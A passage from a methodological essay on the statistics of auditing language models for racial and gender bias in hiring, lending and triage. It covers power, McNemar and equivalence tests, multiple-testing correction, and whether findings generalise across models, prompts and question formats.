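These values of r are assumptions, because the article does not report the correlation. It could be negative within a reply, since the prompt asked for three different adjectives and the model may have chosen them to cover different sides of a person. A negative correlation would strengthen the result. But only nine of the 36 possible pairs among the nine adjectives come from the same reply, while the other 27 come from different runs. If the correlation were −0.2 within replies and 0.2 between them, the average would still be 0.1.

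The correction may also be too strict for matched profiles. Two adjectives for the same person may be similar because both suit someone with technical experience. Since the study has as many women as men with technical experience, this similarity does not make the comparison between genders less certain.

A permutation test avoids guessing r. Within each of the 12 matched pairs, the auditor either keeps the labels "Female" and "Male" or swaps them, so all nine adjectives of a profile always share a label. There are 2¹² = 4,096 possible labelings, and the p-value is the share of them that give a chi-squared at least as large as the observed one. Anyone can run this test on the team's published replies.

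Gao and colleagues had the same problem on a larger scale, because each job posting in their audit supplied four pairs of candidates. They drew 6,006 postings at random, with replacement, from their original 6,006 and recalculated the gap, repeating this 2,000 times. The spread of the results gave a confidence interval that allows for similarities between pairs from the same posting, and their conclusions stayed the same.

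### What a null result can rule out

Dependence weakens a significant result but does not strengthen a non-significant one. For the suggested jobs, the p-value of 0.27 means that a difference this large would be common if gender had no effect. It would also be common if gender had a moderate effect, so "Accept" was the wrong word for this result.

The study can rule out very little, as its counts for sales jobs show. GPT-5 suggested these jobs in 11 of 36 replies for men and 7 of 36 for women, a gap of 11 percentage points. Even if all the replies were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from 9 points in favour of women to 31 points in favour of men.

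Researchers can foresee this problem by calculating a study's power, the probability that its test will detect a real difference of a given size. The usual target is 80 per cent. For two independent groups of n replies and an outcome that occurs with probability p, the smallest gap that meets this target is about

2.8 × √(2 × p × (1 − p) / n)

The number 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a significance threshold of 0.05, and 0.84, for 80 per cent power. With 36 replies per gender and an outcome that occurs half the time, the smallest detectable gap is 33 percentage points, so GPT-5 would have had to suggest a type of job in about two-thirds of the replies for one gender and one-third for the other. If the three replies to a profile had a correlation of 0.3, the 36 replies would carry as much information as 22 or 23 independent ones, and the gap would have to reach about 42 points.

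Field experiments and large model audits often find much smaller gaps. Kline and colleagues estimated a gap of 2.1 percentage points between Black and White names among large American employers. Detecting a gap of 2 points would take about 9,800 independent replies per group. A gap that size would lead an employer screening a million applicants to turn away thousands of people, but a study with 36 replies per gender would almost always miss it.

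### Counting only the pairs that disagree

Auditors can use fewer runs if their test accounts for the matching between profiles. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends McNemar's test for yes-or-no outcomes, and Gao and colleagues used it for their pairs of applicants.

When a model says "yes" to both candidates in a pair, or "no" to both, the pair reveals nothing about which group it favours. McNemar's test therefore uses only the discordant pairs, in which one candidate gets a "yes" and the other a "no". If the name had no systematic effect, about half of these should favour each group, like the results of tossing a coin. With b pairs in favour of one group and c in favour of the other:

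chi-squared = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

For GPT-3.5-turbo, 953 pairs favoured the White candidate and 443 favoured the Black candidate. The other 22,628 pairs received matching decisions. The formula gives 509² / 1,396, or about 186, far above the 3.84 needed for significance. The size of the gap still depends on all the pairs and is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points.

A test that ignored the matching would have compared two separate groups of 24,024 candidates, with about 91 per cent accepted overall, and produced a chi-squared of about 66. The gap would still be highly significant, but an audit without matching would need nearly three times as many candidates to measure it as precisely.

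A large number of discordant pairs does not by itself show that a model favours one group. GPT-5.4-mini had 1,775, more than GPT-3.5-turbo, but 871 favoured the White candidate and 904 the Black candidate (chi-squared = 0.6). Changing the name often changed this model's decision without giving either group a detectable advantage.

McNemar's test needs some adjustment when each profile is run more than once. The first run of a woman's profile has no special connection with the first run of the matching man's profile, so pairing them would be arbitrary. It is better to average the runs of each profile and then test the differences between the averages of matching profiles.

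### Planted disparities and equivalence margins

To conclude that a model treats groups alike, an auditor needs positive evidence that any difference is small. Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant racial difference after correction, and they tried to provide this evidence in two main ways.

They first checked whether their method could detect a known disparity. They planted artificial disparities of four sizes in the patient rankings for medical triage and then ran their usual analysis.

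| Planted disparity | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates track the sizes of the planted disparities, so the analysis was sensitive to them. But the intervals for the two smallest disparities include zero, and an audit with such a result would report no significant difference. The planted disparities therefore support only the claim that these rankings have no large racial gap.

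Equivalence testing gives a more precise answer. Before looking at the data, the auditor chooses a margin, the largest difference that would still count as negligible. The test assumes that the true difference is at least as large as this margin, whereas a standard test assumes no difference, and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. With a threshold of 0.05, the data contradict it when the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies inside the margin.

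Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins from the disparities Lukk had found in charitable aid, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings. They applied the test to the comparison of Black and White job applicants.

| Task | Margin | Largest difference still possible | p-value | Did the bound hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 0.090 points | 0.084 points | 0.029 | Yes |
| Ranking, 150 sets | 0.067 positions | 0.174 positions | 0.325 | No |
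| Ranking, 750 sets | 0.067 positions | 0.052 positions | 0.013 | Yes |

In lending and triage, the confidence intervals for ratings also lie inside the margin, but the rankings are inconclusive. The smallest ranking differences detectable with 80 per cent power were 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, both well above the margin of 0.067. In either area, the audit could have missed a gap of the size that Lukk reported.

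The bound for job rankings deserves some caution because Vohra and Ravikiran collected the extra 600 sets after seeing the first result, as they state, although they had fixed the margin before doing so. The bound for job ratings barely held. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in ratings, from 0.002 to 0.092 points in favour of Black applicants, excludes zero, which is consistent with the bound because a real difference can be smaller than the margin.

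A difference inside the margin may still be harmful. Lukk's figures are a good standard for testing whether his findings extend to hiring, but they were not meant to show how large a disparity must be to hurt applicants. If many candidates are close to the cut-off, a difference of 0.08 rating points could decide who gets an interview. An auditor who wants to clear a model for use should derive the margin from the decisions the model will influence.

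The Italian study cannot establish equivalence for the suggested jobs even with a generous margin of 10 percentage points, because the interval for sales jobs extends to 31 points. To have an 80 per cent chance of establishing equivalence within that margin, an auditor would need about 430 independent replies per gender, assuming that the outcome occurs half the time and there is no true gap.

### Correcting for many tests

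Each test at the 0.05 threshold has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive when no difference exists. With three independent tests, as in the Italian study, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95³, or 14 per cent. With 14 tests it is 51 per cent, and with 36 it is 84 per cent.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For the 14 models in the racial comparison by Gao and colleagues, the threshold becomes 0.05/14 = 0.0036. Two gaps are then no longer significant, those for Grok 4.1 Fast (p = 0.019) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (p = 0.041).

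Vohra and Ravikiran used the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg procedure for their 36 planned comparisons. It limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/36, the second with 2 × 0.05/36, and so on. The last p-value below its threshold counts as significant, together with every smaller one.

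With five tests and p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.025, 0.035 and 0.30, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first four results are significant. Under Bonferroni, only the first would be significant, because the threshold for every test would be 0.01.

Correction protects against false claims of bias, but it also makes real differences harder to find. It is therefore cautious when an audit reports bias, but it makes a finding of no bias easier to reach. In Vohra and Ravikiran's ratings, Black applicants had a small advantage in both hiring and lending that would have been significant without correction. They report that the advantage fell below the corrected threshold, not that it was zero, and acknowledge that a reader could see a small but consistent effect.

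The correction also depends on which tests the auditor counts. An auditor who tries five prompts and three ways of coding the answers but reports only one combination has run many more tests than they report. *A validity-guided workflow* therefore recommends that researchers define the set of tests when they preregister the study.

### When the variability is the finding

In all these methods, variation between runs is an obstacle to measuring the average gap. For an applicant, the variation can matter more than the average, because an employer will probably run her application only once. If the model would accept her in six runs out of ten, her result depends on luck, even if the model is fair to women as a group.

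Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues studied this kind of instability in *Bias in the Tails*. They had four models write four-sentence summaries of invented résumés for recruiters. The first three sentences had to report the candidate's experience, and the fourth had to assess how well it suited the job. Each résumé appeared under eight names, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups. The team ran every version twice, always taking the most probable token, to measure how much the text varied between identical runs. This produced 982,656 summaries.

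Two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma, then acted as recruiters and scored each candidate's fit for the job from 1 to 10. They saw either the original résumé, the whole summary, or only the summary sentence that assessed the candidate. The table gives the results for summaries written by Gemma. The flip rate is the share of name pairs in which one version scored at least 6 and the other scored below 6.

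| Judge | Material | Scores at least 2 points apart among the eight names (%) | Flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Résumé | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Assessing sentence | 14.0 | 8.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole summary | 5.9 | 4.4 |
| Gemma | Résumé | 8.1 | 2.9 |
| Gemma | Assessing sentence | 20.6 | 10.2 |
| Gemma | Whole summary | 8.3 | 4.4 |

When the judges scored the résumés directly, they systematically scored some groups higher than others. When they saw only the assessing sentence, these differences became negligible, but scores for the same candidate under different names differed more. An auditor who compared only group averages would have preferred the assessing sentence, although it made individual decisions less stable.

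It is less clear how much of the instability is related to race or gender. The team looked for cases in which a new name caused an unusually large change in the tone of the assessing sentence. In 72 to 88 per cent of these cases, running the same name again also produced an unusually large change. If the two kinds of change were unrelated, the figure would have been about 20 per cent. Most of these candidates' assessments were therefore unstable even without a change of name.

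The names did have some effect of their own. In the three open models, large changes were more common after changing the name than after rerunning the same prompt, and usually more common between names from different racial groups than between names from the same group. Name length made no difference. This is reasonable evidence that the models responded to the racial signal. But any change to a prompt can alter the output, so the comparison between same-race and different-race names is more convincing than the comparison with an identical prompt. The team also ran each version only twice, which gives little data for estimating how often rare changes occur.

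The overlap suggests an inexpensive safeguard. An employer can run each application twice under the applicant's own name and have a person review it if the two results differ widely. Nghiem and colleagues estimate that this would flag roughly three-quarters of the high-risk cases, without the employer needing to know the applicant's race or gender.

The Italian study's data allow a similar check. Each profile has three replies, so anyone with the spreadsheet can compare how often GPT-5 suggested different types of job to the same person with how often it suggested different types to the woman and the man in a matched pair. If the two rates were about equal, the main finding about the suggested jobs would be how much they depend on chance.

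## External validity: generalising from one model

Ullasci and colleagues tested only GPT-5, but their research questions are about what "GenAI models" suggest to job-seekers. Claims drawn from an audit of one model can vary widely in breadth, and broader claims need more evidence.

| Claim about | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| One version on certain dates | GPT-5 on the ChatGPT web page described women and men differently in August and September 2025 | The audit itself, if it is sound |
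| One product | ChatGPT describes women and men differently | Tests of the versions and settings that people use, repeated over time |
| One developer's models | OpenAI's models describe women and men differently | Tests of several OpenAI models |
| Language models in general | Language models describe women and men differently | Tests of models from many developers, and a reason to think that untested models resemble them |

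The team lists its reliance on one model as a limitation, but it also doubts whether such tools should be used in recruitment at all, which is a claim about all of them.

More runs would not have supported the broader claims. Collecting 72,000 replies instead of 72 would have given the team a very precise estimate for GPT-5 but no information about how much a model from Google or Meta differs from it. An auditor has to test several models to estimate the variation between them.

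### Fourteen models in the same experiment

The hiring audit by Gao and colleagues shows how large that variation can be. Every model received the same prompt. For the race comparison, each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates, one with a Black name and one with a White name, with four pairs for each of 6,006 entry-level vacancies. The gender comparison used names for all four combinations of race and gender, which produced 48,048 pairs of a man and a woman.

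The table shows the percentage-point gap in acceptance rates for a telephone interview. A positive figure means the rate was higher for White or men's names, and a negative figure means it was higher for Black or women's names. An asterisk marks gaps that were not significant at the 0.05 level.

| Model | Release | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
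| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35* | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16* | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | −0.37 | −0.03* |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | −0.16* | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | November 2025 | −0.40 | Not reported |
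| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14* | +0.11* |
| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names by almost exactly the 2.1 points that Kline, Rose and Walters found among large American employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names and four showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that significantly favoured men, and ten of the other 12 with gender results favoured women.

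Most of these gaps are small relative to the acceptance rates. The exception is Claude 3 Haiku, which accepted about 28 per cent of women and 22 per cent of men. The men's rate is 79 per cent of the women's, just below the four-fifths threshold.

Results do not generalise even from one OpenAI model to the next. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White and men's names, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black and women's names, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant racial or gender gap.

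If three auditors had each tested a different model, they would have reached different conclusions. An auditor testing GPT-3.5-turbo would have reported discrimination against Black applicants (95 per cent confidence interval 1.82 to 2.43 points). One testing Llama-3.1-8B would have reported discrimination against White applicants (interval 2.51 to 3.50 points). One testing GPT-5.4-mini would have found no significant difference and could have ruled out a gap of more than half a point in either direction. None of these findings would have held for language models in general, although each would have been correct for the model tested.

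Larger samples would only have made the three auditors more confident. The standard error of the race gap for a typical model in the table is about 0.17 points, but the standard deviation of the gaps across the 14 models is about 1.1 points. Testing more pairs per model reduces the standard error but leaves the standard deviation across models almost unchanged.

### What the contrast between generations rests on

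Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of bias reversed between the models of 2023 and those of 2024 and later. But GPT-3.5-turbo is the only 2023 model in their study, so the earlier results could be peculiar to it. They also report that the race and gender gaps are positively correlated across models, and suggest a common cause. Across the 13 models with both results in the table, the correlation is 0.31, but it falls to −0.07 when GPT-3.5-turbo is excluded.

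The date of GPT-3.5-turbo is uncertain. Gao and colleagues give May 2023 but do not say which version they tested. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists "gpt-3.5-turbo" alongside a version numbered 0125, which suggests January 2024. If Gao and colleagues tested a 2024 version, the audit included no model from 2023. They also date Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, although its official identifier contains the date 1 October 2025 (the table above uses the later date). That error does not affect the conclusion.

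GPT-oss-120b accepted 13 per cent of candidates in the race comparison and 45 per cent in the gender comparison, although the candidates and vacancies were much the same. Gao and colleagues do not explain the difference. Something in the set-up may have changed between the two comparisons, which would make the model's race and gender gaps harder to interpret.

The audit used one prompt, which gave the company, job title, location and date of each vacancy but no job description. The researchers also switched off GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning, so that model's result may not hold for an employer who leaves it on.

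The proposed cause is post-training, the later phase in which developers teach a model how to respond to people. Gao and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that post-training first pushed models towards favouring minority applicants and then towards neutrality. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), six models also favoured women and minorities whenever they showed a demographic bias. The paper offers a similar explanation and describes a cleaner test, comparing a model before and after post-training with all other training data the same. If only the later version favoured Black names, post-training would be the likely cause.

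### Why many models are not a random sample

Testing 14 models is much better than testing one, but it does not allow the kind of inference that pollsters make from a sample of voters. Pollsters draw people at random from a defined population, whereas auditors have no agreed list of models to draw from and choose ones that are well known, affordable and easy to access. Ten of the 14 models came from four companies. The finding that nine of the 13 later models favoured Black names therefore applies to the models tested, and does not mean that the next model has a nine in 13 chance of doing the same.

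Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, warn that models trained on similar data "are not independent draws". *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) found similar stereotypes in the workers that several models invented, and suggests shared training data as a reason. If so, finding the same stereotype in a fifth model adds less evidence than finding it in the first.

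Models can also agree because they were tested in the same experiment. All five models that Keita and colleagues tested gave higher salaries to men's versions of a résumé, whereas most of the models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured women. An auditor who had seen only one of these studies might have thought the direction of gender bias was settled.

In some experiments, models disagree even when they all get the same prompts. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, gave ten models sentences about things like a favourite doll or action figure and asked them to imagine the child who had written each one. Two models attributed stereotypically boyish sentences to girls more often than girlish sentences to boys. Three did the opposite, and five showed no significant difference.

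Since auditors cannot draw a random sample of models, they do better to choose models deliberately, such as those that most recruiters in a country use, and to report the results for each one separately. An average across models would describe applicants' experience only if it weighted each model by the number of applications it screens.

### How audit results age

The Italian study appeared in March 2026, after OpenAI had retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT on 13 February (OpenAI, 2026). Businesses could still use GPT-5 through the API, which lets other software send prompts to a model, but OpenAI will end that access on 11 December 2026 and recommends GPT-6.1 Sol as the replacement. An employer whose screening software switches to GPT-6.1 Sol will be using a model that the audit did not cover.

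The results of Gao and colleagues are also becoming dated. OpenAI scheduled GPT-3.5-turbo to shut down on 23 October 2026, and researchers cannot check the audit's most important result through its API after that date. GPT-4o-mini is due to shut down in January 2027. Open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma are safer choices for a repeatable audit because anyone can keep a copy of the files.

An outdated audit still records how a system behaved at the time. If an applicant claims that an employer's use of ChatGPT harmed her in September 2025, tests of GPT-5 from that month are more relevant than tests of its successors. Researchers can also reuse the audit's method, and can send the published Italian profiles and prompt to a new model in an afternoon.

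An audit's findings can also serve as hypotheses to test again on newer models. In 2024, Fulgu and Capraro reported that three GPT models attributed boyish sentences to girls far more often than girlish sentences to boys. Bolzoni and Capraro found no such difference in GPT-5.5. The earlier study also found that the models considered abusing a man to prevent a catastrophe more acceptable than abusing a woman. GPT-5.5 still showed this gap, with average ratings of 6.10 for a man and 1.04 for a woman on a scale from 1 to 7. It also showed a similar gap for torture, which the older models had not. Only a new test could show which of the earlier findings still held.

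### From a bare model to a hiring product

Gao and colleagues tested models through APIs with only their own prompt added, while Ullasci and colleagues tested a product, including its switch between quick answers and longer reasoning.

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compares how ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini responded to identical prompts sent through their APIs and their web pages. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the APIs. On a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8 against 91.5 per cent) but lower on the web page (90.8 against 93.9 per cent). These are small differences on 200 questions, so the reversal may be partly chance. Adding approximate copies of the products' hidden instructions to the API prompts did not close the overall accuracy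 gap. Wang and colleagues could not confirm that both routes led to the same version of each model, but employers cannot confirm that either.

The same model can also behave differently when it is run in a different way. In Young and Matthews's study of pain treatment, a compressed copy of Gemma 3 on a local computer recommended the high opioid dose about 25 percentage points less often than a fuller copy accessed through an API. The differences between patient groups did not change detectably. A new set-up can therefore change a model's decisions substantially without detectably changing its bias, but an auditor has to test the new set-up to know whether the bias has changed.

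A hiring product adds more steps around the language model. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes commercial tools that extract information from résumés, match candidates to jobs, predict personality and analyse video interviews. Suppose a keyword filter passes 60 per cent of men and 50 per cent of women, and a language model then accepts half of each group. An audit of the model alone would find no gap, even though 30 per cent of men and 25 per cent of women pass both steps. Human reviewers could then widen or remove that gap.

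*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) followed about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies through a public employment agency in Barcelona. The agency's analysts chose keywords, searched a commercial platform and drew up shortlists by hand. The vendor did not disclose how the platform matched candidates, and nobody recorded why an analyst chose one person over another. Overall results for women and men were statistically indistinguishable, but in jobs with mid-range salaries women reached the shortlist at 79 per cent of the men's rate. The overall shortlisting gap shrank from 6.5 points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022.

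These figures do not prove discrimination, because the data did not include candidates' skills or experience. Matched synthetic profiles would control for these better. But an audit of the search platform alone would have missed the analysts' choices, and an audit from 2017 would have been a poor guide to 2022.

### When one model is enough

Some auditors can fairly say that they did not set out to study language models in general. The Italian team chose ChatGPT because it is widely used, and Wang and colleagues report that it has more than 900 million weekly users. A bias in a product with that many users matters even if no other product shares it.

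The reply works if the claim names the product, version and dates, and the auditor tested the product through the same route and with the same settings as its users. A present-tense claim also needs a new test after each major update. A claim about recruitment needs evidence that recruiters use the product for the task in question. The Italian study meets the condition on access because the team used the ordinary web page with default settings, but it provides no evidence that recruiters ask ChatGPT to describe candidates in three adjectives.

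As with profiles, one clear case is enough to refute a general claim. If a vendor says that current language models treat Black and White applicants alike, a sound audit that finds a clear gap in one current model refutes the claim, but finding no gap in one model is only weak evidence for it.

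## External validity: generalising from one prompt and one question format

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models but gave them all the same prompt, so their results could still depend on that prompt. The same is true of the results of Ullasci and colleagues.

| Choice | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Rate this application from 1 to 5" | "Give this application a score between 1 and 5" |
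| Role and instructions | A recruiter under time pressure | An HR expert with training in fairness |
| Question format | Rate one candidate | Rank four candidates |

If one audit asks a model to rate candidates as a recruiter and another asks it to choose between them as a career adviser, nobody can tell whether the role or the question format made their results differ.

### The prompt as a measuring instrument

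A prompt also determines what the answer means. "Should this applicant get an interview?" calls for a recommendation, while "How likely is this applicant to get an interview?" calls for a prediction. A model whose predictions account for discrimination by employers could give Black applicants a lower number on the second question and still recommend everyone equally on the first. If an auditor used only the second question and reported that the model discriminates, the audit would have a construct validity problem, however many models and profiles it covered.

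An auditor can tell the two threats apart by showing both prompts, without any results, to people who do the job and asking whether a correct answer to one would always be a correct answer to the other. If so, the prompts measure the same thing, and a gap that appears under only one of them is a problem of external validity. If not, the prompts measure different things, and the auditor has to decide which of those things the claim is about.

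In some runs of his study of charitable aid, for example, Lukk added a few words after "funding priority" so that the model had to consider either who would benefit most or who was most deserving. He compared people whose need had an outside cause with people who had brought it on themselves. For the median model, the first group's advantage was $165 under the original wording, $280 with the words about benefit and $381 with the words about desert. A charity could easily think that one person would benefit more and another deserves more, so these prompts fail the test. Lukk also tried replacing "Below is" with "The following is", which would pass it.

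The audit of GPT-5 gave the model the role of a career adviser, who works for the job-seeker, but its conclusions concern recruitment, where the model would work for the employer. Testing more wordings of the adviser prompt would not fix this mismatch.

A harmless rewording can also change the measurement by changing the form of the answer. If a new prompt leads a model to write "I would invite her" and the auditor's script accepts only "yes", the measured acceptance rate will fall even though the decisions are the same. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested models on twelve prompt templates and found that much of their apparent sensitivity came from rigid scoring. The sensitivity shrank when a language model judged the answers. The tests measured general performance, but rigid scoring can also affect an audit.

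### How much wording matters

Researchers often cite *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (An, Acquaye and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that results depend on the prompt. Five models wrote more than two million emails telling named applicants the outcome of their applications, from prompts that did not specify the outcome. The models often favoured White over Hispanic applicants, but the pattern changed from one setting to another.

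The team built the study's 820 templates by combining five wordings, four of them paraphrases by ChatGPT, with 41 job settings and four levels of qualification. Mistral-7B accepted 42.9 per cent of White women and 52.8 per cent of White men described as "somewhat qualified", while at each of the other three levels the two rates were within one percentage point of each other. But "somewhat qualified" describes a different candidate instead of rewording the same description, so the result mainly shows how a bias can appear in borderline cases. The main tables average over the five wordings, so they show little about the effect of wording itself.

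Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki (2024), in *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations*, gave 12 models the same multiple-choice questions in nine versions of a prompt. One question, for example, asked who the secretary was after a text about a man and a woman at a board meeting. The versions differed only in the task instruction and in whether the answer options had capital or small letters. On questions where the text contained the answer, each model's bias score (from −100 to 100) varied by 13 to 34 points between versions. The ranking of the models by bias score also changed.

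These were older open models. Even with worked examples in the prompt, eight of the 12 answered only 32 to 39 per cent of those questions correctly, close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing among three options. A model that is close to guessing may well respond to the layout of the options, so the figures probably exaggerate how sensitive a current model would be.

Evidence from hiring is more relevant. Burema, Schuth and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two smaller models on hiring decisions in Dutch in *A Dutch Benchmark to Assess Social Bias in LLMs*. All four were sensitive to how the prompts were written, although Burema (2025) qualifies this with "to some extent" in the thesis behind the benchmark, *Evaluating Dutch Social Bias in Large Language Models*.

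By contrast, the two rewordings that Vohra and Ravikiran tried in hiring did not detectably change the gap between Black and White applicants. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* also describes a hiring audit in which disparities persisted after the researchers changed the evaluation prompts.

The two sides disagree less than it seems. Vohra and Ravikiran made small edits, used current models and accepted only a number as the answer, which limits how much wording can affect the result. Their result gives good reason to doubt that any trivial rewording can reverse an audit's finding. Wording could still matter, because the confidence intervals are consistent with a paraphrase shifting the gap by more than the advantage Black applicants had in the ratings. When the gap is that small, an auditor needs several wordings even if each has only a slight effect.

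### Role and instructions

Changes to the instructions can have much larger effects. Keita and colleagues asked for three salary estimates per candidate, giving the full profile each time and changing only the opening clause. The table shows the amount by which the estimate for the man's version exceeded the estimate for the woman's when the model was given the role of a regular recruiter. An asterisk marks a gap that was not significant.

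| Model | "Based on the name only" | Based on name and pronouns | Based on the entire profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | $2,297 | $1,827 | $1,130 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $1,774 | $1,825 | $899 |
| DeepSeek | $3,486 | $3,685 | $1,924 |
| Llama | $1,009 | $362* | $2,082 |
| Mistral | $4,846 | $4,734 | $2,088 |

With the middle instruction, an auditor would have found no significant gap for Llama and the largest gap of all for Mistral. With the last instruction, the two models look the same. The answers to these instructions aren't interchangeable, because a salary based on a name is a different quantity from a salary based on a career.

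Having the models answer as a senior HR expert changed their average salary estimates more than it changed the gap between men and women. Llama's average rose by $6,960 and Mistral's fell by $9,310, but both models still gave higher estimates on average for the men's versions of the profiles. Some of Mistral's change may be due to the set-up, since over two-fifths of its answers in the senior role came from a separate run on a local computer.

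Changing the role a prompt assigns to a model can also change the task. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models acting as recruiters gave women lower scores when the job posting used assertive, stereotypically masculine language. The effect disappeared when the models played job-seekers and rated their interest in the job. The paper suggests that taking on a persona suppresses the stereotype, but the experiment also changed the task from judging someone's suitability for a job to judging one's own interest in it.

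### Rating, deciding and ranking

Whether an audit detects a very small preference can depend on the question format. Suppose a model slightly favours women, by 80.1 points to 80.0. If it rates each candidate in whole points, both get 80 and the audit finds no difference. If it has to choose between them, it may pick the woman every time. The choice shows the direction of the preference, but ratings give a better estimate of its size.

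In hiring audits, the measured bias can depend on the question format. The Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* describes a study in which models choosing between a man's and a woman's résumé picked the woman's more often, although their ratings of single résumés were close to parity. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (2026) used the same kind of choice with 22 models and showed each pair twice with the names swapped, so that differences between the two résumés could not explain a preference. Gao and Kreiss similarly report that, for pronouns, counting only the model's choice tended to produce a larger bias than measuring the probabilities behind it.

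Forcing a choice can enlarge a preference but should not reverse it. Lukk reported a reversal in a study where 14 models rated appeals for aid one at a time from 1 to 5 and also ranked several appeals side by side. In the table, a positive number means the group did better than White claimants, and an asterisk marks a difference that was not significant.

| Group | Rating (points) | Ranking (positions) |
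|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.09 | No detectable difference |
| Hispanic | +0.06 | −0.044* |
| Asian | +0.05 | −0.067 |

The clear reversal is for Asian claimants. For Black claimants, the advantage disappeared in the rankings but did not turn into a penalty.

Lukk argues that such format effects can explain why earlier audits disagree. But most of the audits he surveys, including several on each side, asked models to judge one candidate at a time, which counts against this explanation. Format is a better explanation for the results of a 2024 audit by Nghiem and others, which he also discusses. GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B preferred women when choosing among candidates but assigned them lower salaries than equally qualified men. However, the two tasks differed in the outcome they measured, hiring or salary, as well as in format.

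### A test in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They used the same 40 names as Lukk and had five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, judge applications in three formats: a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision and a ranking in sets of four. The audit took 40,726 requests, including checks and extensions.

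The 36 planned comparisons covered every combination of area, format and group (Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants compared with White ones, and women compared with men). None was significant after correction. The table compares the rating advantage of Black over White names with Lukk's figure.

| Area | Advantage in rating points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Charitable aid (Lukk) | +0.090 | 0.05 to 0.14 |
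| Hiring | +0.047 | 0.002 to 0.092 |
| Lending | +0.045 | 0.016 to 0.074 |
| Triage | +0.003 | −0.015 to 0.021 |

The advantage in hiring is about half of Lukk's, but the difference could be due to chance. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.023, so the difference of 0.043 has a standard error of about 0.032. The advantage had no visible effect on decisions. Black applicants' shortlisting rate was 0.2 percentage points lower than White applicants', with an interval for the difference from −0.5 to 0.2.

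The direct test of a reversal was inconclusive. The Black-White gap in ratings differed from the gap in rankings by 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that this interval is wide enough to include a reversal of the size Lukk published. Their strongest evidence is the equivalence test for job rankings, which had a margin of 0.067 positions.

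That margin is Lukk's figure for Asian claimants, and he found no ranking penalty for Black claimants. The study therefore shows that Black job applicants do not face a penalty as large as the one Lukk reported for Asian claimants. For Asian job applicants, the group most likely to show a reversal on Lukk's evidence, the interval for the difference between formats runs from −0.29 to 0.24 standard deviations. Together with the 36 null results, these findings are enough to reject the idea that ranking generally produces large penalties for minorities. Ranking could still produce a small reversal for some groups, or penalties in lending and triage as large as those Lukk found.

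Vohra and Ravikiran allowed tied ranks and Lukk did not, and whether this matters is also an open question. Vohra and Ravikiran suggest that part of Lukk's reversal may come from forcing the models to put people in order. This seems unlikely to explain much, because the models did not treat any of the disguised sets as a tie, and all the ranking estimates come from those sets. Lukk's result also barely changed, from 0.067 to 0.065 positions, when he included the ties that some models had given against instructions. Running the same sets with and without permission to tie would show whether the difference matters.

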